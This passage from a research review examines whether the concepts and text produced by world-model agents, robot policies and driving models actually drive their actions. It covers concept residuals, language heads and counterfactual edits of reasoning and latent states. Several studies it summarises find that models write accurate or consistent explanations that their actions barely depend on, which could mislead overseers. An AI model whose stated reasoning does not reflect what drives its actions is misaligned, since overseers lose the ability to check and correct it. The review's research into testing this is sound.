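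eᵢ = pᵢ eᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) eᵢ⁻

No list of objects covers everything a robot needs to know, so Balloch added one more vector, the residual, for whatever the named concepts leave out. The prediction heads and the policy receive all the concept vectors together with the residual. Two terms join Dreamer's usual loss:

L = L_Dreamer + β_con L_con + β_orth L_orth

L_con is the error in predicting which concepts are present. L_orth is the average size of the inner product between each concept's vector and the residual, so minimizing it pushes the residual to point in a different direction from the named concepts.

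Balloch first trained the model on recorded demonstrations of 90 pick-and-place robot tasks. The model predicted the concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9 per cent on held-out recordings. This accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that always answered "absent" would be right 95 per cent of the time about an object that appears in one scene in twenty. The agents then learned one task by trial and error and had to adapt to a changed version of it.

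Balloch compared the full model with a version that had the same architecture but neither extra loss, and with one that had only the orthogonality loss. All three adapted about equally well when the target object or the robot started in a different place. The full model adapted better when the robot had to grasp a different object, or when something blocked or unblocked its path. Its concept vectors also changed least during adaptation. These results are evidence that the full model protects knowledge during adaptation, as Balloch intended, but they don't show that the policy acts on the named concepts. Balloch expected that changing a concept would change the predictions that depend on it, but the results include no test of this.

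The residual comes from the full latent state, and nothing restricts what it contains. The concept loss keeps the named concepts accurate, but the policy could learn to read only the residual. The concepts would then have no more effect on the agent's actions than the output of a separate head that the policy never reads.

The orthogonality loss doesn't close this route, because two orthogonal vectors can hold the same information. Suppose the concept vector for "mug" is (1, 0) when there is a mug and (−1, 0) when there isn't, while the residual is (0, 1) when there is a mug and (0, −1) when there isn't. Their inner product is always zero, yet either vector reveals whether there is a mug. The concept vectors can also carry undeclared information. The network computes eᵢ⁺ and eᵢ⁻ from the latent state at every step, so the vector for "mug present" can also indicate where the mug is.

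### Whether an agent can keep a residual

Research on image classifiers confirms that residuals can weaken the link between concepts and answers. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) describes the trade-off as better performance in exchange for leakage, and tests three ways of separating the concepts from the residual. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) points out that when a person corrects a concept, the residual usually stays the same. If a user changes "black wings" to "white wings", for example, the residual may still encode black wings. The paper therefore models the concepts and residual as one joint Gaussian distribution, so that correcting a concept also shifts the parts of the residual statistically tied to it.

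*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because concept lists in practice are almost always incomplete and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In a bird classification experiment with 22 concepts, a model without leakage got 47.6 per cent right, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unlabelled values got 73.3 per cent.

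Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that such models can stop responding to their concepts, and finds that the outcome depends on training. The remedy is an additional loss:

L_int = average of −log p(y | x, with every concept set to its true value)

This loss trains the model to give the right answer after someone has corrected all its concepts, which encourages it to use them. With the loss, the model with 500 unlabelled values became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each bird species were also in the top five of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the loss. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5.

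A world-model agent could use the same method during training, by replacing its predicted concepts with true ones from the simulator and requiring good predictions and actions. This would improve on Balloch's design for anyone who wants the agent to use the concepts, but the description would still be partial. An overseer could confirm that the agent responds to "mug" and still not know what other information it gets from the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this limit but argues that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts explains no more and is much less accurate.

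### The older dispute over language as a bottleneck

Some years earlier, researchers studying learning from a few examples faced the same choice between a bottleneck and a side objective. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) showed a model four images that shared a pattern, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and asked whether a fifth image fitted it. During training, the model had human-style descriptions of other patterns. At test time it had no descriptions, so it wrote ten candidates, kept the one that best matched the four images, and judged the fifth image by that description alone.

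The bottleneck model got 70 per cent right, against 64 for both a model without language and one that had to predict the descriptions as an extra training objective. On a task that required working out an editing rule from five examples, the bottleneck model got 76 per cent right, against 62 without language and 59 with the extra objective. Andreas and colleagues concluded that language helps more when decisions must pass through it than when it is an additional training signal.

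Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They noticed that the model with the extra objective in the earlier comparison had used separate networks for the example images and the test image, and that only the example-image network had learned from language. They trained a single network for both, added the error in predicting the descriptions to its classification loss, and discarded the language decoder after training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

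| Model | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| Language as bottleneck | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Language as extra objective | 67.3 | 61.2 |

On shapes, the bottleneck and the extra language objective perform too similarly to tell which is better. On bird photographs, the bottleneck scores 7 points below the extra objective and also does worse than using no language. Mu and colleagues had only 20 descriptions per bird species, and the bottleneck model had to generate new ones at test time, which often contained errors. A model trained with the extra objective does not need a correct description at test time.

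Mu and colleagues have the better evidence on accuracy, the point in dispute, because they fixed the earlier comparison. That evidence doesn't settle which model's descriptions are worth reading. If the bottleneck model describes a bird's beak wrongly and then misclassifies the bird, the wrong description caused the mistake. Mu and colleagues note that their own decoder would produce similar language, but its descriptions would not affect the answer.

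A bottleneck can determine a model's answer even when its words are wrong. Andreas and colleagues found that their model often classified images correctly although its descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Sometimes part of a description was enough, for example when recognising a circle was enough to classify the image. In the editing task, the model also did better with its own descriptions (80 per cent on validation examples) than with those written by people (75 per cent), some of whom wrote things like "I have no idea".

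Andreas and colleagues also tried a task with actions. An agent had to find treasure that was always buried at the same distance and direction from some landmark. It generated 100 descriptions, tried the behaviour that each one produced, and kept the best. This found good behaviour faster than a comparison agent that used learned task codes instead of words. While the agent follows the chosen description, its choices depend on the text by design. Further training on reward improved its score but allowed its behaviour to drift from the description.

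### Planning through named concepts alone

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) tests control with a world model that has no residual. The model, CGWM (concept-grounded world model), turns an image of a grid into a truth value between 0 and 1 for each concept in each cell, such as "the agent is here" or "there is lava here". These values are the whole latent state. The model then computes the next state using logical rules written by people, for example that an agent that moves right ends up in the next cell unless there is a wall. To plan, it uses only the first image, predicts the results of possible action sequences, and adjusts the actions until the goal formula ("the agent eventually reaches the goal") is as true as possible.

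Andreoni and colleagues compared CGWM with LeWorldModel, a neural world model whose latent state has no named parts. They gave the neural model some advantages, including a reward at every step and a new observation every five actions. In a puzzle where the agent slides across ice until it hits something, CGWM solved every test case and the neural model solved 69 per cent. In a game with two rooms, they changed the rules so that the door kept opening and closing. With the new rule written in and no retraining, CGWM solved 95 per cent of cases, against 7 per cent for the neural model.

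CGWM's plans depend on the named concepts by construction, which provides the evidence of action relevance that the experiments with textual states lack. The design also limits leakage. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the undeclared information was useful because a second network had learned to decode it, but CGWM's rules have no trainable parameters and so cannot learn to do this.

The model still needs careful training for the names to be correct. It learned its concepts from the rules and from a few yes-or-no labels per episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. A rule such as "if the agent moved right and stayed put, there is a wall" is also satisfied if the model predicts that the agent is never at any location. Andreoni and colleagues had to block the gradient into the "if" part to prevent this. With a different version of the logic, the model failed to learn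 the concepts no matter how much data it had.

The comparison doesn't show that named states are better for planning than unnamed ones. When the neural model was given an image, a linear probe could read the concepts from its state as accurately as CGWM recognised them. The neural model did worse than CGWM at predicting the next steps without images, because it had learned its dynamics from data while CGWM had the exact rules. A fairer comparison would give both models the same rules or have both learn their dynamics.

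The environments were also deterministic and fully visible, so the agent never had to remember anything. Andreoni and colleagues leave incomplete rules and partial observation to later work. An agent in an unfamiliar house that must remember a bottle in another room would face both.

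## Whether the policy uses what the language head can read

A planner whose entire state is a list of named concepts, like the one Andreoni and colleagues built, has to act on those concepts. In Dynalang and other agents with a separate language head, the policy may not use what the head describes, because the head and the policy each learn their own way of using the same input vector.

### What a joint loss leaves open

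Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer's world model, actor and critic with separate parameters (φ, θ and ψ) and separate losses. Lin and colleagues keep this arrangement in Dynalang, where the language loss is part of the world model's loss. The language loss doesn't contain θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. It is the same whether the actor ignores the bottle's location or walks straight to the bottle. Gao and colleagues make a similar point in their proposition about leaky models, which can predict perfectly while ignoring their own summaries.

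The policy may not use what the language head can read, even when the two share more of the network. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, the policy, value and explanation heads all take the output of one memory, but each head has its own weights. The explanation loss trains the memory but not the policy head's weights.

A loss that scores words and actions together can leave the same gap. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied a robot policy that writes a short plan and then moves. Its training loss is

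L = λ_reason L_reason + λ_act L_act

where L_reason is the error in the plan's words and L_act is the error in the movements, given the plan that goes with the demonstration. Neither term compares the plan that the robot writes with what its movements go on to achieve. On tasks like those in training, the written plans were 100 per cent accurate, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. In one example, the plan named the soup and the gripper took the cream cheese.

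Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap using components outside the policy. The policy proposes several sequences of movements, a simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a separate vision-language model picks the sequence whose predicted outcome matches the plan. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and beat competing methods by up to 15 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

The action term encourages the policy to use the plan wherever the plan predicts the right movement better than the camera image does. Whether a policy uses a described feature therefore depends on what else predicts the right action and how easily the policy can learn from each source. A language loss can make a source easier or harder to learn from.

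### An illustration with two features

The following example is an illustration and does not model any published agent. The latent state holds two numbers, A and B, each either +1 or −1. The language head describes A and never mentions B. In training, A and B always agree, and the correct output for the policy is +1 when both are +1 and −1 when both are −1. The policy is linear:

output = w_A · A + w_B · B

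Any weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the minimum-norm solution, 0.5 and 0.5, which has the smallest w_A² + w_B². If A and B later disagree, their contributions cancel and the policy has no preference.

Suppose the language loss has made A, the described feature, three times larger, so that the state holds 3A. The weights must satisfy 3w_A + w_B = 1, and the minimum-norm solution is w_A = 0.3 and w_B = 0.1. The output is then 0.9A + 0.1B. When A is +1 and B is −1, the output is 0.8, so the policy follows A. A has nine times as much influence as B because its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies a value three times as large. If the language loss makes A k times larger, the coefficient on A is k²/(k² + 1).

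The reward never favoured A over B, and the policy came to depend on the described feature only because the language loss had made it easier to learn from than the other.

The result changes if the reward depends on B alone and the training data include cases in which A and B disagree. If the two features vary independently, only w_A = 0 and w_B = 1 fit every case, however large A is, so the policy does not use A. The language head can still describe A in a way that is accurate about both the world and the latent state, but A no longer affects what the agent does.

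Many real tasks fall between these cases. Suppose the reward depends on B, and A agrees with B 90 per cent of the time. The best weights are still 0 for A and 1 for B. But with A enlarged threefold, its contribution at first grows 7.2 times as fast as B's, and it shrinks only as errors accumulate on cases where the two disagree. If training stops early, the policy may still depend on A, which is described but doesn't affect the reward.

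The example simplifies in two ways that matter for Dynalang. A real actor has several layers and can rescale its inputs, so the exact shares won't carry over. The language loss also may not enlarge anything, because the sampled part of Dynalang's state, z, consists of codes whose entries are 0 or 1. Training could still store the same fact in several codes, and in the linear example nine copies of A have the same effect as one copy three times as large.

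### From the odd-one-out agents to Dynalang

The example may explain the result in *Tell me why!*, where colour, shape and texture predicted reward equally well and agents chose by whichever feature their explanations mentioned. Without explanations, more than half the choices followed colour, which the paper describes as the simplest feature. In the example's terms, colour was already the largest feature. This interpretation fits the data, but the paper didn't measure how strongly each feature appeared in the agents' memory.

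In those agents, the policy's gradient also reaches the shared memory, so the state adapts to what the policy needs. If the policy begins to rely on A, training on reward can enlarge A in the memory, which makes the policy rely on it more. The same gradient can enlarge B if the reward requires it.

Dynalang's actor cannot change the state in this way. It can still come to rely on the enlarged feature A, because it learns from a state in which A is large, but it cannot amplify A further or correct the state. The language loss could push B out of the state, because the two KL terms limit how much unpredictable detail the codes can hold, and the actor could not restore it. The main protection is the world model's reward loss, which favours keeping features that predict reward.

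The reward head can also bias the policy toward the described feature. Dynalang's actor learns from imagined rewards, and the head that predicts them is trained on the same state. If A and B always agreed in the agent's experience, the head's predictions may depend mostly on A. It would then predict reward for following A in imagined states where the two conflict, and the actor would learn to follow A. Lin and colleagues' experiments do not test this, and it could happen with any feature that a prediction loss makes prominent, whether or not the prediction is in words.

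### Robot policies that encode an instruction and act on the scene

Experiments on robot policies show the two-feature problem in larger models. In these policies, the readable feature is the user's instruction and the competing feature is the scene.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on the Object group of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that An and colleagues also used. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future video. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. They repeated the test on real robots with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

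The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

| Setting and model | Went for the original object | Completed | Went for the newly named object | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object, FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
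| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

All four policies succeed on at least 98 per cent of these tasks with the original instructions, so the usual success rate does not reveal the problem. The two world-action models, which are most like Dynalang in that they predict the future, follow the new instruction no better than the other two policies.

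Linear probes on the instruction's internal vectors recovered the newly named object with nearly perfect accuracy in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This is easy, because those vectors come from positions where the object's name has just entered the network. Dynalang's language head has a similar task, since it reproduces the token that the encoder has just received. A policy could make almost no use of the word even when a probe or language head recovers it accurately.

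The structure of the benchmark suggests why the policy follows the scene over the instruction. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed LIBERO's task files in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* and found that the Object group has a different scene for each of its ten tasks, while the Goal group uses one scene for ten different goals. In the Object group, the scene therefore predicts the right action as well as the instruction does, but in the Goal group only the instruction identifies the task.

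Jiang and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. They replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence and counted how often the policy still completed the original task.

| Model | Object, original instruction | Object, random sentence | Goal, original instruction | Goal, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 4.0 |
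| FastWAM | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 12.0 |

On the Goal tasks, the policies fail without the right sentence, so the same models do use language when nothing else predicts the goal. On the Object tasks, a random sentence disrupts the policy, so the text affects its computation, but replacing only the object names with random nouns still left π0.5 with a 96.6 per cent success rate. Sensitivity to text is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses what the text means.

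Jiang and colleagues also examined the models' internals to look for a cause of the failure. They added up how much each kind of input contributed, through the network's attention, to the vectors that produce movements. Instructions accounted for 26 to 28 per cent in π0.5 on LIBERO, and for about 1.7 per cent on a second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. After fine-tuning, the instruction's internal vectors varied more with the scene and less with the named object. They say these measurements don't establish the cause of the failure.

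### Where in the network the action comes from

Copying internal vectors from one run to another, a technique called activation patching, gives more direct evidence about cause. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applied it to π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The policy runs once with the instruction "pick up the banana", for example, and once with "pick up the apple". The experimenter replaces some internal vectors in one run with those from the other and records how the planned movement changes.

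The study measures the effect as

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

where τ_o is the original path of the gripper, τ_patch is the path after the replacement, and τ_ref is the path that the policy takes when the instruction really names the other object. E is 0 if the replacement doesn't move the path towards the reference and 1 if it moves it all the way.

MolmoBot's action module receives input from all 36 layers of the language model, but replacing the input from layer 24 alone gave an E above 0.5, and replacing the input from three neighbouring layers gave nearly 0.7. A version trained with only those three connections succeeded on 46.7 per cent of simulated tasks, against 46.9 per cent for the full model. When the researchers fine-tuned the released model to use a single connection, it succeeded on 44.5 per cent of tasks with layer 24 and 17.8 per cent with layer 12.

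A probe at the wrong layer could accurately describe information that hardly affects the policy's movement. The kind of content matters too. In the early and middle layers, the vector for the object's name determined which object the policy selected, while later text positions carried information about where to reach. Choosing where to probe is simpler in Dynalang, because its language head and actor both take (h, z) as input.

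These results appear compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly ignores the named object. They tested π0.5 after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object, where each scene has one task, while the patching study defines E only for cases in which changing the instruction changes the path. Together, the studies suggest that such an architecture can act on the instruction but that fine-tuning can teach it to rely on the scene.

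### Changing the text that a robot writes

Some robot policies write out their reasoning before they move. This allows a sharper experiment, in which researchers change the text, keep the image fixed and see whether the movement changes.

Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a passage of reasoning before every ten movements. They worked on LIBERO-Goal, where the image is consistent with all ten goals. They replaced each object's name in the instruction, the reasoning or both with another name from the benchmark, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes per condition.

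| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | The policy's own, with wrong object names | 76.5 |
| Wrong object names | The policy's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong object names | What the policy writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3 |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and every one of the ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Replacing the text would have made no difference if it only repeated what the image already determined.

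Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would recover to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs, but the gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction was still in the input, so it may have continued to affect the movements directly. Inserting the text also doubled the markers around the reasoning, and they didn't measure how that affects success. They didn't test an empty reasoning text with the wrong instruction, which would separate the benefit of correct text from the benefit of removing wrong text.

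When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues scored only the intended goal, so the drop doesn't show that the robot acted on the objects named in the reasoning. They inspected five of these episodes, all from one task. The robot succeeded in three and acted on the wrongly named object in the other two.

Wrong reasoning lowered performance by 6.2 points on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object, compared with 19.3 on Goal in the same earlier set of runs. This pattern matches Jiang and colleagues' results with random sentences. The policy depends most on the text when the image does not determine the goal.

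### Driving models and the reasons they give

Driving is a harder case, because the cameras show most of what determines the right manoeuvre. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that write an explanation such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before planning a path. They edited the explanation in five ways:

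- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- Swap inserts the decision from another scene.
- Rewrite has a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate replaces the decision with a fixed template that reverses it.

A model might react to any change in wording, so for each scene the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives each edit's effect on the average distance between paths as a percentage of the camera effect.

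| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether there is any text. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to what the text means. Its path moves under all three edits that change the decision, but hardly moves when the text is deleted. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture and differ mainly in that Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning. Training therefore appears to be able to change how much a policy uses its own text, as we would expect from the two-feature example.

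Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled. The low percentages support this, but blanking every camera is an extreme change, so even a fifth of its effect could be a considerable change of path. A model that ignores false text may also be behaving well. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the edited text describes a clear road, a safe policy should follow the cameras. LIBERO-Goal avoids this problem because its images don't contradict any of the goals.

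### Accurate text that the policy does not need

Manalu and colleagues ran a second test without editing anything. They selected scenes in which the model's text committed it to moving left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and data | Path matched the stated direction | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
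| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA nearly always states the right direction, but replacing its stated decision with one from another scene barely changes its path. The text and the path may both follow from the same images and driving instructions, without the path depending on the text. An overseer could use the text to predict where the car will go, but editing the text would be a poor way to correct the car.

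Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse. Its path responds to edits that change the meaning, but its stated direction matches the path no more often than chance. The measure could explain part of the mismatch, because many of the statements concern small nudges within a lane, and on a curved road the end point of the path may depend more on the curve than on the nudge. Even so, the two tests clearly measure different properties, and passing one is only weak evidence of passing the other.

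In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction. They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. By their definition, reasoning is faithful only if a change to any step carries through to the action and the camera image cannot restore the original decision by another route. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right.

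They consider this requirement impractical to optimise directly, so they train a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step is consistent with the one before it: the scene description with the image, the justification with the description, the decision with the justification, and the path with both the decision and the justification. They prove that a faithful policy passes all these checks if the checker is perfect. However, a policy that passes them isn't necessarily faithful, because it can write fully consistent text while computing the path in some other way. AutoVLA's stated directions, for example, are consistent with its path but influence it only weakly.

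Their training results show that driving skill and text can be only loosely connected. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany after training on US data. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the consistency scores.

| Training | Path error | Scene description fits the image, per cent | All steps consistent, per cent |
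|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.117 | 48.0 | 27.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on path error | 4.169 | 51.7 | 43.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on path error and Pinocchio's score | 4.324 | 69.2 | 61.4 |

Training the planner on path error alone cut that error by about a third, while the share of accurate scene descriptions rose by less than 4 percentage points. Rewarding consistency improved the descriptions and made the paths slightly less accurate, but it cannot show that the planner used the descriptions.

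In earlier work, Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models trained with and without reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning often planned the better path even when its text was equally good or worse.

They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes and tested whether the text and the path both responded. The Pinocchio-trained planner gave a matching response in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 per cent, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is five scenes against three, too few to support a general claim. A more informative result is that the Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded appropriately in 31.8 per cent of scenes, mostly without text that accounted for the response.

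### Why text edits are indirect evidence about a side head

Most of these policies generate text before acting and take it as an input. Dynalang generates text with a separate head, so changing the words during an episode would not change any action, but the actor might still depend heavily on the bottle's location in the latent state.

Manalu and colleagues excluded the driving model OmniDrive because its planner does not take the written reasoning as input, so their edits to that reasoning could not have affected the planner. Among the models they kept, ORION comes closest to having a side head, since its planner receives an internal vector instead of the written words. ORION's planned path hardly changed when they changed the decision in the text, but this result measures only the influence of the words, and the planner could have received the same content from the images.

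Most research on language in robots studies text that the robot uses. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers and found that 97 included at least one targeted test, in which changing the language component, or its connection to the rest of the system, had a measured effect on behaviour. In 85 papers, a matched comparison separated the claimed contribution of language from its main alternative explanation. This is a better record than one might expect from the warnings about readable but unused text. However, the audit included only systems in which language can affect behaviour, and excluded those that use it only to describe behaviour afterwards. It therefore provides little evidence about language heads that only describe, where such tests are most needed.

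### The latent-edit test

The direct test for an agent like Dynalang is to edit its latent state instead of the text. The experimenter changes the state along the direction the language head uses to choose its words, measures how much the agent's actions change, and compares this with the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction.

HomeGrid makes it easy to set up. The agent has the task "get the bottle" and received the hint "the bottle is in the living room" some steps ago, and the bottle is out of view. On a copy of the state s, the experimenter feeds in "the bottle is in the" and lets the model predict the next word. The direction that matters to the head is the one that most increases the probability of "kitchen" relative to "living":

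g = ∇ₛ [log p(kitchen | s) − log p(living | s)], and u = g / ‖g‖

The edited state is s′ = s + αu, where α is just large enough to change the predicted word. The random comparison is s + αr, where r is a random direction of length 1. The actor chooses its next action from the original state and from each of the edited ones. The effect of an edit can be measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability both before and after the edit.

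In the two-feature example, the test would detect whether the policy uses A. With A = B = 1, the enlarged A and weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the output is 1. Flipping A from 1 to −1 in the state changes the output to −0.8 and reverses the decision. If the reward depended on B alone, the weights would be 0 and 1, and flipping A would leave the output at 1. The head's description of A would change in both cases.

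#### Choosing the size and the direction

An arbitrary α may produce a state unlike any the agent has met, and the actor's response to such a state means little. One remedy is to copy a value from a real run. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) did this with the language model Llama-2-7B, taking the component along a probe's direction for a person's year of birth and replacing it with the component from a prompt about someone else. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the other person's. In HomeGrid the second run would be the same episode with the hint "the bottle is in the kitchen", and the edit would be

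s′ = s + [(s_kitchen − s) · u] u

The head's direction may also differ from the one the actor uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* shows that probes can find directions that differ from those the model uses. If Dynalang's state stored the bottle's room in two places, the head could learn to read one copy and the actor the other. An edit along u would then change the sentence but not the actions, even though the actor depends on the bottle's room. To guard against this, *Pretty Linear Liars* compares its probes with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent on the effects of edits. In HomeGrid, this method would look for the direction where replacing the state's value best makes the agent behave as if it had received the other hint.

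#### Comparisons that a positive result must survive

A language direction can beat a random edit even if it is nearly irrelevant to the actor. In a state with 1,000 numbers, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, with any particular direction that the actor uses, so a language direction with an overlap of 0.1 would beat it by about three to one. The test therefore also needs an upper reference, such as the change in behaviour when the experimenter replaces the whole state with the one from the kitchen run. The measure E from the patching study would work here, with the kitchen run's actions as the reference.

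*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds requirements for recurrent world models. An edit should have a different effect from an edit that changes nothing, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. In HomeGrid, an edit that moves the plates to the kitchen shouldn't change where the agent looks for the bottle. An edit should also produce the intended sequence of later states, not just change an immediate readout.

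This last condition is hard to meet in Dynalang. The encoder computes a new z from the image, the token and h at every step, so a change to z alone disappears unless it has passed into h. The experimenter would have to edit h as well, or repeat the edit at each step, and then record which room the agent enters first. Moving the codes in z slightly in some direction would also give the actor values between 0 and 1 that it has never received. Replacing whole codes with those from the kitchen run would avoid this.

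An edit can also damage unrelated information. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) offers a way to limit this in robot policies. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a vector as a small number of active features, here written c, and then reconstructs the vector from them. The experimenter scales only the chosen features, giving c′, and adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original vector:

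h′ = h + Dec(c′) − Dec(c)

Whatever the autoencoder fails to capture stays in place. The study judges such edits by the robot's behaviour over whole episodes.

#### What has come closest

Researchers have already edited the memory of recurrent policies and changed their behaviour. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents usually needed about 250 steps of exploration before their behaviour converged. Starting them with the memory state from a converged run cut this to about 50. Randomising the components of that state that a correlation analysis had ranked highest, while keeping the rest, raised it back to about 250. Such tests are therefore feasible in principle, but those components had no description in words, so the experiment doesn't test whether a description is relevant to action.

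Running the test on one trained agent would show whether its policy uses what the language head describes. Testing whether joint training is responsible would also require a second agent, identical except for a stop-gradient before the language head. If training on language made the policy depend on the described content, as the two-feature example suggests it can, edits along the described direction should change the jointly trained agent's actions more than the second agent's. The difference should be largest on tasks where another feature predicts the reward equally well, and smaller where both agents already have to remember the bottle to earn the reward.

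## Whether the text reports the agent's belief or repeats its training labels

The latent-edit test can show whether the policy uses the content that a language head describes, but not whether the words describe what the agent believes. Training compares the words only with target sentences, so the source of those sentences shapes what the head learns to describe.

### Where the target sentences come from

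Target text can come from four sources:

- Speech in the environment. Dynalang's head learns to output the token that the agent has just received, whoever or whatever produced it.
- The simulator's true state, which a script turns into sentences. Lampinen's explanations came from this source, and so do the hints that the agent hears in HomeGrid.
- Human annotation, such as the bird descriptions that Mu and colleagues used.
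- The agent's own quantities, such as its estimate of future reward, which a script turns into words.

STRAT's five-line state trace mixes these sources. Nasir and colleagues fill its slots as follows.

| Slot | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Position and direction | The agent's true coordinates and heading in the simulator |
| Goal | The task's rules, which the agent never sees |
| Subgoal | A plan worked out from the rules, and the simulator's record of which steps are complete |
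| Inventory | The simulator's record of what the agent carries after the action |
| Last action | The action that the agent took |
| "Closer", "farther" or "same" | The change in the critic's value estimate |

The last action is the agent's own output, but any observer could record it. The network also receives its previous action as an input, so the head may only need to copy it. Only the progress slot has a label that depends on something inside the agent. It uses the difference between the critic's estimates before and after the action:

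ΔVₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The label is "closer" if the critic's estimate rose by more than 0.00001, "farther" if it fell by more than that, and "same" otherwise. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns a high value to an empty corner, and its estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.46 as the agent walks there, away from the goal. The label is then "closer", which correctly reflects the rise in the critic's estimate even though the agent is farther from the goal.

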